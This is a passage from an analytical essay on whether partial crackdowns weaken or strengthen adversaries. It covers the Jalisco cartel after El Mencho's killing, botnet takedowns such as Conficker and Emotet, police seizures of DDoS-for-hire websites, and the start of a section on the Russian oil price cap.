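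Removing its competitors made CJNG much stronger. It did not necessarily make Mexican trafficking as a whole stronger, since at least some of CJNG's new business had belonged to its rivals.

### The killing of El Mencho

On 22 February 2026 Mexican special forces, with help from US intelligence, raided the hiding place of CJNG's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes ("El Mencho"), in Tapalpa, Jalisco. He died of his wounds on the way to Mexico City. Within hours the cartel was burning vehicles and blocking roads in 20 states. Twenty-five members of the National Guard died.

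Vision of Humanity's *Cartel fragmentation and Mexico's prospects for peace* reports that the number of violent events rose more than tenfold on the day of the killing and returned to its previous level the next day. The figures come from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. Wrate and Saul found Jalisco tense but relatively calm at the start of April.

In March García-Ponce had set out three possibilities: regional commanders might divide the territory peacefully, the cartel might break into warring factions, or the government might follow up with a sustained campaign against the cartel's money, commanders and political connections. He thought the second was most consistent with past research. So far the evidence favours the first, with some signs of the third. In June Mexico's security secretary said that CJNG had kept its regional leaders (Corona, *SSPC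 detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*, 2026). In October US analysts judged that it had not broken up, though government pressure had weakened it somewhat (Vanguardia, *Descartan en EU fractura de CJNG, tras muerte de 'El Mencho'*, 2026). By mid-November it was trying to expand in the state of Guerrero through alliances with local groups (Alcántara Contreras, *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG*, 2026).

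Why CJNG held together is unclear. García-Ponce describes it as a network of regional franchises used to running themselves. If so, the removal share was small, because the regions could do most of what the leader did. But ACLED's *El Mencho's killing triggers nationwide escalation* describes CJNG's command structure as more vertical than its main rival's. If that is right, a quick succession may have mattered more. By March, the cartel had reportedly settled on a new leader, Juan Carlos Valencia.

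The Sinaloa Cartel fared very differently after the 2024 arrest of Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, which led to months of fighting between its factions. The arrest started a war and the killing did not, which is the reverse of what Phillips's results would suggest. Two cases can't overturn a statistical finding, but they suggest that a cartel's condition before it loses its leader matters at least as much as how it loses him.

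Nine months is long enough to have seen the surge that Calderón and colleagues found, but too short to test for the later increase that Phillips found. Homicide figures alone also cannot establish whether killing El Mencho helped. Vision of Humanity's *El Mencho is dead* shows that the national homicide rate was already falling in 2025 and early 2026, so a further fall would not mean that his killing had helped. In Jalisco, official murders fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, while disappearances rose by 231 per cent, according to a university report that Wrate and Saul cite. Official murder counts include only the bodies that the authorities find and classify as murders, so a fall could reflect a change in how cartels dispose of their victims rather than a decline in violence.

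## Four operations against botnets: Conficker, GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and Emotet

An infected computer keeps running the software that criminals installed, but it does nothing new until somebody who controls the botnet sends it instructions. A cartel's gunmen can carry on without their leader or find a new one, so cutting a botnet off from its operators should do more damage than removing a cartel leader. Sometimes it has, but in other cases the operators were back within weeks.

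### How a botnet gets its orders

In the simplest botnet design, the operators send instructions from a command server, and every infected machine stores that server's IP address. Defenders who find the address can ask the hosting company to switch the server off.

Operators responded by using domain names, such as example.com, instead of fixed addresses. If they lose a server, they point the name at a new one. Defenders, with help from the registries that manage endings such as .com or .uk, can block a name or point it at a computer of their own, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then report to the sinkhole, which lets the defenders count them.

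To get around that, some operators use a domain generation algorithm, which produces a new list of domain names at set intervals, often daily. The operators can work out the list in advance and need to register only one name, while defenders have to block them all. Other botnets work peer to peer, with infected machines passing orders to each other without a central server. Some operators also sign their orders cryptographically, so defenders who take over a name can block orders to the machines but cannot issue their own.

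A takedown is a coordinated seizure or disabling of the servers, domains or accounts an adversary uses. It usually leaves the malicious software on the infected machines, so operators who restore a single link can recover the whole botnet. In late 2008 Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, lost its command servers when its hosting company, McColo, went offline. The security company FireEye registered Srizbi's backup domain names before the operators could. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that this worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the operators regained control.

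Other botnets besides Srizbi also used McColo. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that spam worldwide fell by two thirds or more after McColo was shut down, then returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. It also describes how the operators of another botnet, Mariposa, regained its domain names by bribing a company that registered them. Srizbi and Mariposa both recovered, and neither is known to have ended up larger than before.

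### Conficker, 2008–09

Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. Computers without the patch were still at risk, and by late December the worm had infected at least a million. Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day and tried them in search of instructions.

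Researchers soon worked out the algorithm Conficker used to generate domain names, and some began registering the names one by one at their own expense. By early February 2009 they had joined Microsoft, antivirus companies, the major registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, in what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block names ending in .cn. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name Conficker would generate for the next ten days.

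Conficker's author, whom nobody has publicly identified, responded within four days with a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Later that month, the author made a much bigger change, releasing a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 registries, most of them belonging to individual countries. Machines infected with this version could also pass updates directly to each other.

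*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) concludes that blocking domain names does not scale. Conficker's author only had to rewrite some code, while the defenders had less than three weeks to persuade more than a hundred registries to cooperate. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order.

The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach the machines, because each one tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If they picked names at random, about 1 per cent of the machines would try any one name that the defenders missed that day. The author would have needed about 70 such names to reach half the machines, whereas one was enough under the old scheme. Some members of the group suspected that the list was a decoy to use up their time and that the real danger was the direct link between machines.

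The group is known to have failed twice, on 10 and 17 March, to register a name on the old list. In all, nearly a million machines moved to the new version. Nothing happened on 1 April, after weeks of alarming press coverage, and the Rendon Group reports that the defenders had blocked all of that day's names. A week later the author used the direct link to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on the upgraded machines. Blocking the names did nothing to prevent this, so the decoy theory may have been right. The update was the last thing the author is known to have done with Conficker, and it was set to remove itself on 3 May.

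Far more machines had not upgraded. A year after the outbreak, the first two versions were still on an estimated 5 to 13 million computers, which the group had kept out of the author's reach. The upgraded version was visible at more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 but at only 300,000 to 400,000 by December. The author had learned from the defenders and built a tougher botnet, but it was much smaller, so Conficker is not an example of partial action backfiring.

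It is harder to judge how much credit the group deserves. Conficker's author never seemed to try very hard to regain the lost machines. The publicity and Microsoft's offer of $250,000 for information leading to an arrest may have frightened the author. The Rendon Group also mentions a theory that the whole botnet was a feint to distract from more profitable malware.

The group contained Conficker without neutralising it, and its members thought their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Containment also required daily work. By mid-2009 registries were asking how long they would have to keep blocking domain names, and some later stopped blocking the names on the longer list. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the defenders took control, although the attackers had abandoned them.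 Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought a neutralised botnet was not worth cleaning up. But the infected machines can attract other threats, and some of the infections overlapped with those of the next botnet, GameOver Zeus.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus, which emerged in 2011, stole bank passwords that its operators used to send victims' money abroad. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014). It also spread CryptoLocker, which encrypted people's files so that its operators could demand hundreds of dollars to unlock them.

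The infected machines passed orders to each other, so there was no central server to seize. If a machine could not reach any others, it fell back on a list of generated domain names. Defenders who broke only the network between machines would have left this fallback working.

In late May 2014 the FBI, police from more than ten other countries and a group of security companies acted together against GameOver Zeus. Under a US court order, they redirected the infected machines to substitute servers. In a parallel operation, police seized CryptoLocker's command servers. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run the botnet, but he remained free.

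The effect was immediate. SC Magazine's *CERT Polska tracks nosedive in Gameover Zeus traffic* reports that the GameOver Zeus traffic recorded by Poland's national computer emergency team fell within about a day from 1,000 to 2,000 packets a minute to the low hundreds or almost nothing. A Danish security company told Grooten that new CryptoLocker infections had dropped from 8,000 a day to almost zero (*Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?*, 2014). In July prosecutors told the court that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) reports that the number of infected machines had also fallen by 31 per cent.

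The researchers who had helped were surprised that the operators did not fight back. Krebs on Security (2014) reported the first attempt to revive the botnet on 10 July, about five weeks after the takedown. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* (2014) describes a simpler botnet, whose machines found its central servers through a list of 1,000 domain names generated each day. The operators hosted those servers on another criminal group's network. When the researchers captured one of the names, 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. That is an undercount, because the new version had only just appeared and the researchers were watching one name. But even a hundred times as many machines would have been less than 4 per cent of the old botnet.

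The revived version is a good example of Windle and Farrell's argument that criminals forced to change methods usually end up with worse ones. Its operators had lost the network between machines and did not replace it with anything more sophisticated.

GameOver Zeus is the clearest success among the four operations. The defenders took control of almost all of the botnet at once and kept it, whereas FireEye gave up control of Srizbi after two weeks. They also avoided damaging their own sources of information. Grooten notes that earlier takedowns had swept up researchers' sinkholes along with the criminals' servers, and thinks this was less likely in 2014 because several researchers had helped plan the operation.

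Bank theft continued, however. By autumn 2015 the police were pursuing two other programs that stole bank details, Dridex and Dyre. Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) note in *Marked for Disruption* that Upatre, a program that installs other malware, delivered both GameOver Zeus and Dyre. Some of the crime had probably passed to other operators, so the total harm may have fallen much less than the botnet did.

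### TrickBot, 2020

In November 2015, Russian police moved against the operators of Dyre, a program that stole bank details. A similar program called TrickBot appeared the following year, and the US Treasury says it evolved from Dyre. TrickBot also began by stealing bank details. By 2020 criminals were also using it to break into company networks and install Ryuk ransomware, and Microsoft estimated that TrickBot had infected more than a million devices since 2016.

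Two operations hit TrickBot in the weeks before the US presidential election, which officials feared ransomware could disrupt. In September 2020 someone, reportedly US Cyber Command, sent the infected machines a false setting that made them look for commands at their own address. In October Microsoft obtained a court order and began disabling command servers with partners in other countries. It identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent.

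But the 94 per cent covers only the servers Microsoft had found, and servers are cheap. The operators had found 59 new ones within days. They were still free, and they still had their software, their customers and many of the infected machines. The operation removed a far smaller share of what would have been hard to replace.

New TrickBot infections appeared within days or weeks of the takedown. On 28 October US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware attacks by criminals using TrickBot and a newer program, BazarLoader. The operators had been using BazarLoader since the spring, so the takedown cannot have caused them to develop it, though it may have hastened their switch to it.

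By February 2021 Check Point, a security company, ranked TrickBot as the most common malware it detected. This doesn't show that the operation against TrickBot backfired, because police had just taken down Emotet, which had ranked first, and TrickBot could have moved up without infecting any more machines.

Microsoft had said from the start that it expected the operators to rebuild, and a few weeks of disruption before an election may have been worthwhile. TrickBot recovered and lasted until February 2022, when its operators shut it down themselves. By then, antivirus programs had become good at recognising it, and the people behind it had moved to newer software and to Conti, a ransomware group.

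### Emotet, 2021

Emotet also began as a bank-theft program, in 2014. Its operators later sold other criminals access to infected computers, and TrickBot's operators were among their customers. Emotet spread through emails that looked like replies in the victim's own correspondence. The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

On 27 January 2021 Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's several hundred servers. They redirected the infected machines to police servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspects. The authorities then sent the infected machines a replacement program set to remove Emotet automatically on 25 April, a step the Conficker Working Group never managed to take.

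The operators who were still free therefore had almost nothing to reconnect to, and Emotet disappeared for nearly ten months. In mid-November 2021, researchers noticed that machines infected with TrickBot were installing a new version of Emotet, which had once delivered TrickBot to its own victims. TrickBot was the partner best placed to undo the near-complete operation against Emotet, and it was still running because the 2020 intervention against it had been only partial.

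The new Emotet encrypted its traffic differently. Within a month it had also begun to install Cobalt Strike directly, instead of through TrickBot. Intruders use Cobalt Strike to take over networks, and this change gave victims less time to react before a ransomware attack. Emotet was more dangerous in this respect, but it was also smaller. By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 infected machines since Emotet's return. The earlier figure of 1.6 million covers a period more than twice as long, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

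Emotet sent large waves of spam in 2022, stopped for months at a time and largely fell silent after the spring of 2023. The police takedown had kept it almost entirely inactive for nearly ten months, and its later recovery was incomplete. Nothing suggests that the takedown left Emotet stronger than it would otherwise have been.

Operation Endgame, a campaign by European and US police that began in May 2024, seems designed to prevent this kind of rescue. Its first round targeted TrickBot and five other programs that criminals use to install or support malware, all in the same week. Police took down more than 100 servers, seized more than 2,000 domains and arrested four people. They also asked the public for information about the person they suspected of running Emotet. A second round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers and led to international arrest warrants for 20 people. German police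 also named a Russian, Vitaly Kovalev, as TrickBot's leader.

Attacking many operators at once has not stopped them from returning. Bumblebee, a first-round target, was back by October 2024, and the police had to target it again in the second round. DanaBot, another second-round target, reappeared after about six months. Both interruptions lasted several months, longer than TrickBot's in 2020.

### What takedowns miss

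Operators may recover because the defenders overlooked part of the botnet. Nadji and colleagues developed a way to measure how much a takedown missed. They began with the domain names it had targeted and used old traffic records to find the servers behind them. Then they listed the other names that had pointed to those servers and picked out any that known malware had contacted or that an automated system had given a bad reputation. Finally, they compared how often computers looked up these suspicious names and the names the defenders had taken. If the suspicious names received four times as many lookups, the takedown had probably missed a lot.

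They applied this method to three operations by Microsoft. The worst result came from the 2012 action against 3322.org, a Chinese domain service that criminals used heavily. Microsoft took over the whole service and redirected the names it considered malicious. Names with known links to malware received about 14 times as much traffic as the ones Microsoft redirected. The names it left alone continued to work, now on professional-grade equipment, so the action may have slightly improved the service for criminals.

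In the 2012 takedown of a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, domain names with a bad reputation received about four times as much traffic as those listed in the court order. Microsoft had redirected more names than the order listed, and the ratio was about two when compared with all the redirected names. The operation also seems to have taken domain names from another group of defenders, who had been using them to monitor infected machines.

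The 2011 takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, was nearly complete by this measure. The domain names in the court order stopped working on the day of the takedown, and the other malware-linked names that Nadji and colleagues found received no more traffic than the ones in the order. But new versions of Kelihos appeared soon afterwards, and the malware's peer-to-peer backup may have helped the operators rebuild. A takedown can therefore disable nearly all the domain names and still fail if it leaves a second channel open.

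These ratios are rough because legitimate websites can share a server with criminal ones, reputation scores can be wrong, and the researchers counted lookups rather than infected machines.

Nadji and colleagues then examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013, running the malware in a laboratory and making its command servers appear dead. Twenty-five of the botnets had no backup, and 17 had a fixed list of spare addresses, which defenders could also seize. Only three could keep generating new domain names or switch to a peer-to-peer network. The researchers conclude that seizing domain names alone would probably disable 42 of the 45.

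Most operators had evidently not prepared for a takedown. This supports acting against ordinary botnets, provided that defenders find all the addresses first. The result is less reassuring about the most capable operators, who are the most likely to be among the three. The experiment also tested only the backups already built into the malware, not what operators would do once they had time to write something new.

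### What operators do afterwards

Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations, Dridex, Dorkbot and Dyre, from October 2015 to September 2016. Police acted against all three in the first months of that period. The study used records of downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week.

Dorkbot, which stole data and installed other malware, lost servers and domains in early December. Its network activity fell sharply, but the researchers found no lasting effect. Its main downloads had been moving from one country to another before the police acted, which may have made it harder to disrupt.

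The action against Dyre consisted of arrests and seizures in Moscow in mid-November. The researchers had little data on Dyre itself, so they tracked Upatre, the program that delivered it. Upatre's activity had been rising quickly until the arrests, then dropped sharply. Over the following months it moved from .com domains to .ru and .net domains, and from widely spread email services to a more centralised set of servers. This is displacement, but the move to more centralised servers does not fit the idea that pressure makes an adversary disperse.

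Dridex is this section's best candidate for a backfire. Police redirected its domains between 9 October and 8 December 2015, after arresting one of its operators. During those two months Dridex used more and more servers, eventually in up to 35 countries, and it continued to grow for some time afterwards. It also began to install other criminals' malware, which it had not been known to do before. Ife and colleagues think the operators may have been retaliating, or expanding because they expected to lose servers.

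But the records begin on 1 October, only eight days before the police operation and after an earlier one had started, so they can't show whether Dridex was growing before the police intervened. Its operators may have been planning a busy winter anyway, and without the takedown the botnet might have grown even faster. Dridex's activity fell again in the second half of the year, and the researchers could not determine why. They say they can only speculate about causes, and that botnets that attract a takedown may differ from those that do not.

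A larger analysis that they cite, by Edwards and colleagues in 2015, statistically modeled spam from different internet providers. Most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. Those in which the authorities seized something had the greatest long-term effect. A takedown in one region sometimes reduced spam in other regions and sometimes increased it.

### The action of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets at once: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets contained more than three million devices, mostly household ones such as routers and web cameras, which their operators used to flood websites with traffic. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026) reports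 that the targets included some US Defense Department websites. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers in the United States, while police in Canada and Germany acted against people suspected of running the botnets.

An earlier, smaller intervention concerned Kimwolf, a botnet that grew out of Aisuru in October 2025 and spread quickly because it could reach devices behind a home network's protection. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness that made this possible. Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat, but several other botnets then appeared that copied its way of spreading and competed for the same devices.

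This was at least displacement to other operators. Publication backfired if the copycats learned the method from Synthient and together infected more devices than Kimwolf would have alone. But they could also have learned it by studying Kimwolf, and publication allowed manufacturers and owners to fix the problem. We can't tell from the number of devices infected in March whether publication backfired, because nobody knows how many Kimwolf would have infected if Synthient had not published.

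Acting against four competitors at once had a clear advantage over removing one. If the police had taken down only Kimwolf, JackSkid could have picked up its devices, much as CJNG gained when the Mexican government removed its rivals. Acting against the suspected operators as well as their servers also avoided one of the weaknesses of the TrickBot operation. But criminals who had nothing to do with the original four botnets can still take over any router that stays vulnerable. The figures announced in March describe what the botnets had done before the action, so they can't be used to judge whether it led to lasting damage, recovery or a backfire. That depends on how many of the three million devices their owners have since repaired and how many of them other operators have taken over.

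## Police seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

People with no technical skill can buy the kind of attack that botnets like Aisuru launch. Websites called booters or stressers sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, or about $20 for unlimited use. Most attacks last five to ten minutes. They rarely bring down a big site with professional protection, but they can knock a household or an unprotected server offline. Customers use them to beat opponents in online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Operators usually claim to offer customers a way to test their own networks, and many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

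Many booters use a technique called reflection. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the return address, so the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. Replies from enough servers will fill the victim's connection.

### Counting attacks

Researchers can measure this market far better than cocaine smuggling. They run honeypots, decoy machines that pose as badly configured servers and record the victim's address whenever someone tries to use them in an attack. Honeypots miss attacks that don't use reflection, but about three quarters of booters also advertise a running total of the attacks they have carried out. Operators could invent these totals, but Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* that the ten most active booters' figures varied as real counts do. The totals also fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

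In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used data from two networks of honeypots, weekly totals from 207 booters and 32.9 million attack records from NETSCOUT, a company that helps networks defend against denial-of-service attacks. They also hosted the warning page to which police redirected visitors from seized sites, so they could count the people who still tried to visit. They read 1,704 forum posts and collected more than 34,000 messages from booters' channels on Telegram, a chat service. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters before the seizures, which gave them unusual access and perhaps a reason to hope the operation worked, though their assessment of it is not especially favorable.

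### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, the authorities seized 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in the first wave.

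A new domain name is cheap, and 25 of the 48 booters returned, after a median of 19 hours. Most of them used the old name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. The other 23 did not return. After the second wave, all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The booters' customers were slower to move to the replacement domains. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while the replacements levelled off at about 5,000 after the first wave. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 per cent. One reason may be that a major directory of booters had shut itself down, so customers had trouble finding the new addresses. Three quarters of the people who visited seized sites tried only one of them. Some customers didn't notice the seizures. For about six weeks, a booter that the police had already closed received a surge of some 500 automated orders a day, most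 of them from one account that was probably a reseller's.

Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. The table shows how the estimate varies with who counted the attacks. The percentages are converted from the coefficients of their statistical model, which accounts for trends and seasonal variation.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Modelled fall after the first wave | Modelled fall at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
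|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No significant change |
| NETSCOUT, traffic of the type used in reflection | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No significant change |

The last column weakens the case that the seizures worked. In two of the four data sets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, as they did after the first wave a year later. But all four counts fell in 2022, and NETSCOUT's reached its lowest level of the period. NETSCOUT also found no significant fall in a type of attack less associated with booters, which suggests that something had affected booters in particular. The seizures probably did reduce attacks, but Vu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the effect because they may include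 an ordinary Christmas lull.

The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any data set. The two honeypot networks showed changes in opposite directions, so a modest effect either way could have gone undetected.

Attacks recovered even though most visitors to the seized booters did not come back. This was partly because two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of seizures. The police had therefore seized half of the booters but probably removed less than half of the market's capacity, and new small booters then made up the difference. The customers who gave up may also have been mostly occasional users, who accounted for many visits but few attacks.

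### The smaller seizure of December 2018

Four years earlier, on 19 December 2018, the FBI had announced the seizure of 15 booter domains and the arrest of three operators. Collier and colleagues found that the number of attacks was about a third lower than expected for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues say that attacks recovered in about six weeks after both the 2018 and 2022 seizures. By either estimate, the December 2022 operation did not reduce attacks for longer, although it seized more than three times as many domains.

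In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined traffic at two internet providers and a major exchange, where networks connect to each other. After the 2018 operation, much less traffic was flowing to the servers that booters use for reflection, but they found no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims. Collier and colleagues reply that this study covered too few months to allow for seasonal changes. Kopp and colleagues' count of victims also covered only large attacks that used one internet protocol, while Collier and colleagues found that most of the fall was in attacks using another.

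Kopp and colleagues argue that a booter's website only sells the attacks, and that seizing it leaves the badly configured servers used in them online for anyone to use. One booter they studied reappeared within three days at an address registered six months before the seizure, and its customers' old passwords still worked.

Closing a place where booters advertise can reduce attacks, though. The longest lull that Collier and colleagues found began in October 2016, when HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter adverts after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Attacks were about 30 per cent lower for 13 weeks. The booters could carry on, but they were harder to find and compare.

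### Advertising to potential customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to deter potential customers by buying Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, assuming that people mostly attack targets in their own country. They scaled both series to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to -0.1, practically flat. British attacks started growing again a couple of months after the campaign ended.

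The comparison with the United States, like the untouched bays in the green crab study, makes this fairly strong evidence. A British court sentenced a teenager for booter offences just as the adverts started, but the fall in attacks that followed the sentence lasted only three weeks. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results, which is a bigger reason for caution.

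If the British result is right, growth in attacks depended heavily on new customers, and the adverts deterred them. Existing customers apparently carried on as before, since the number of attacks stopped growing but did not fall.

### The market since 2023

Police have continued the seizures, taking 27 domains in December 2024 and nine more in May 2025, when Polish police also arrested four administrators. Several of the four had run sites that US authorities had already seized, according to the US Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

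A larger operation followed in April 2026. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to identified users. Europol says the campaign is now in a "prevention phase". The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) lists search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results and warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

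In September 2026 the US authorities seized NightmareStresser, one of the oldest booters. They had already seized one of its domains in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate of more than 550,000 users. Customers had used the service for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022, according to *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (Alaska Native News, 2026).

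NightmareStresser clearly recovered from its first seizure, but what has happened to the market as a whole is less clear. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* says that booters have "continued to proliferate". The department's announcements in May 2025 and September 2026 use the same phrase, so it looks more like standard wording than a measurement. The police announcements count domains, arrests and warnings, so we can't tell from them whether there are fewer attacks than in 2023.

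### Operations that target trust

Criminals who buy from strangers online have to trust that the seller will deliver and isn't a police officer. Police sometimes run operations to destroy that trust.

In 2017 the authorities closed AlphaBay, a dark-web drug market, while Dutch police secretly controlled a rival, Hansa. Many AlphaBay customers moved to Hansa. Displacement is normally a drawback of partial intervention, but here it helped the police gather information. Vu and colleagues note that such covert operations raise questions about entrapment.

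The move to Hansa shows that AlphaBay's customers wanted to keep trading, but not whether the drug trade shrank afterwards. Research on other operations gives little reason to expect a lasting fall. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, an earlier police action against dark-web drug markets. It found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months and drug consumption fell by less, with no observable long-term effect. Another study they cite found that revenue on such markets seemed to rise after heavily publicised prison sentences, which means the publicity backfired if it caused the rise.

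The NCA adapted the Hansa idea for booters. Before the seizures of December 2022, it set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered. Officers visited a few of these people in person. The fake sites drew only 7,001 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after about a week. But in March 2023 the NCA revealed that it had run them, so that customers would wonder whether the next booter they found also belonged to the police.

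There is some evidence that users and operators lost confidence. Five years earlier, people on HackForums had mostly talked about how unskilled the British police were. After the seizures, more of them worried about arrest, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. The day after the first wave, one operator wrote that the income was risky and could not last, and another later tried to sell a booter's source code. Vu and colleagues describe the effect as cumulative, with repeated police action gradually making users feel less safe and persuading some operators to leave. This evidence is weaker than the attack counts because HackForums had banned booter adverts years before and its members no longer seem to be major customers.

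LockBit, a group that rented ransomware to other criminals, was a tougher target. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its servers and used its own website to expose its activities. LockBit resurfaced within a week. But the operation was meant to frighten away the group's partners, so how many of them still worked with LockBit months later, and how much money they brought in, would be a better test than how quickly the group recovered technically.

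### Did the booter market grow stronger?

Booter operators learned from the seizures. In the first wave, 43 of the 49 seized domains were registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily reach them, compared with 9 of 13 in the second. After the first wave, booters that bought a new domain typically needed eight hours to get it working, while the nine booters whose domains the police seized twice needed one hour the second time. The samples are small, however, and operators took longer overall to return after the second wave, apparently because they waited before buying new domains.

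The 2018 seizure closed two of the three largest booters, which also helped the third take about 60 per cent of the recovering market. Collier and colleagues see this as an advantage for the police, because a market that depends on one booter is easier to disrupt. The large booters that survived the 2022 seizures did not gain in this way.

Attack counts provide a more direct test. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, which summarizes Vu and colleagues' study, reports that after six weeks attacks had in some cases passed their earlier levels. But the study gives no evidence that they exceeded the level they would have reached without the seizures.

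The clearest harmful reaction occurred in the Netherlands after police closed Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018. Dutch officers led the operation. Attacks worldwide fell by about a fifth for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands rose to nearly two and a half times the expected number for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume that customers or operators were taking revenge on the Dutch police.

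A switch to botnets could do more lasting damage. From March 2019 the booters' own attack counts kept growing while reflection attacks levelled off, and Collier and colleagues believe that booters were turning to botnets that send traffic straight to the victim. These attacks can be harder to filter out. The seizures may have encouraged the change, but criminals were already using botnets this way. In October 2016, more than two years before the FBI's first mass seizure, attackers used a botnet called Mirai to disrupt Twitter, PayPal and Netflix.

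## The price cap on Russian oil and the tanker fleet that formed around it

Booter operators can replace a seized domain within hours for a few dollars. A country that exports its oil on other people's ships should find it much harder to adapt, because a tanker costs tens of millions. Russia was in that position when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports relied on Western insurance, finance and other services. Oil had supplied more than 40 per cent of the federal budget.

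In May 2022 the European Union agreed to ban those services for all Russian oil exported by sea. Insurance made the ban powerful, because Western companies insured most of the world's tankers and ports are reluctant to admit a tanker whose owner could not pay for a spill. But Russia produced about 11 per cent of the world's oil, and governments feared that losing much of it would raise prices everywhere. The United States suggested a price cap instead.

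The cap took effect on 5 December 2022. The G7 countries, the EU and allies such as Australia let their companies insure, finance or carry Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. On the same day, an EU embargo ended most of the bloc's own imports of Russian crude by sea. Similar measures for refined products followed in February 2023.

### Why governments left the oil flowing

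The US Treasury wanted the cap to keep the world supplied with oil while limiting the money available for the war, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. FREE Policy Briefs puts Russia's production cost at $5 to $15 a barrel and the world price at the time at $80 to $100. A barrel that costs $15 to produce earns $75 in profit when sold at $90 and $45 when sold at $60. At the lower price, Russia would lose a large part of its profit but would still do better by selling the oil than by closing the well.

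Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro had reached similar conclusions before the cap began. In *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022), they compared a forced discount with a limit on volume. They found that the discount would put more of the burden on Russia and that importers would even gain from it. But they warned that Russia might refuse to sell at the lower price, causing the supply cut that governments wanted to avoid.

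Russia mostly chose a third option, moving its oil without Western services. The cap applied only to oil that travelled with those services, so Russia could charge whatever buyers would pay for the rest.

### How Russia got round the cap

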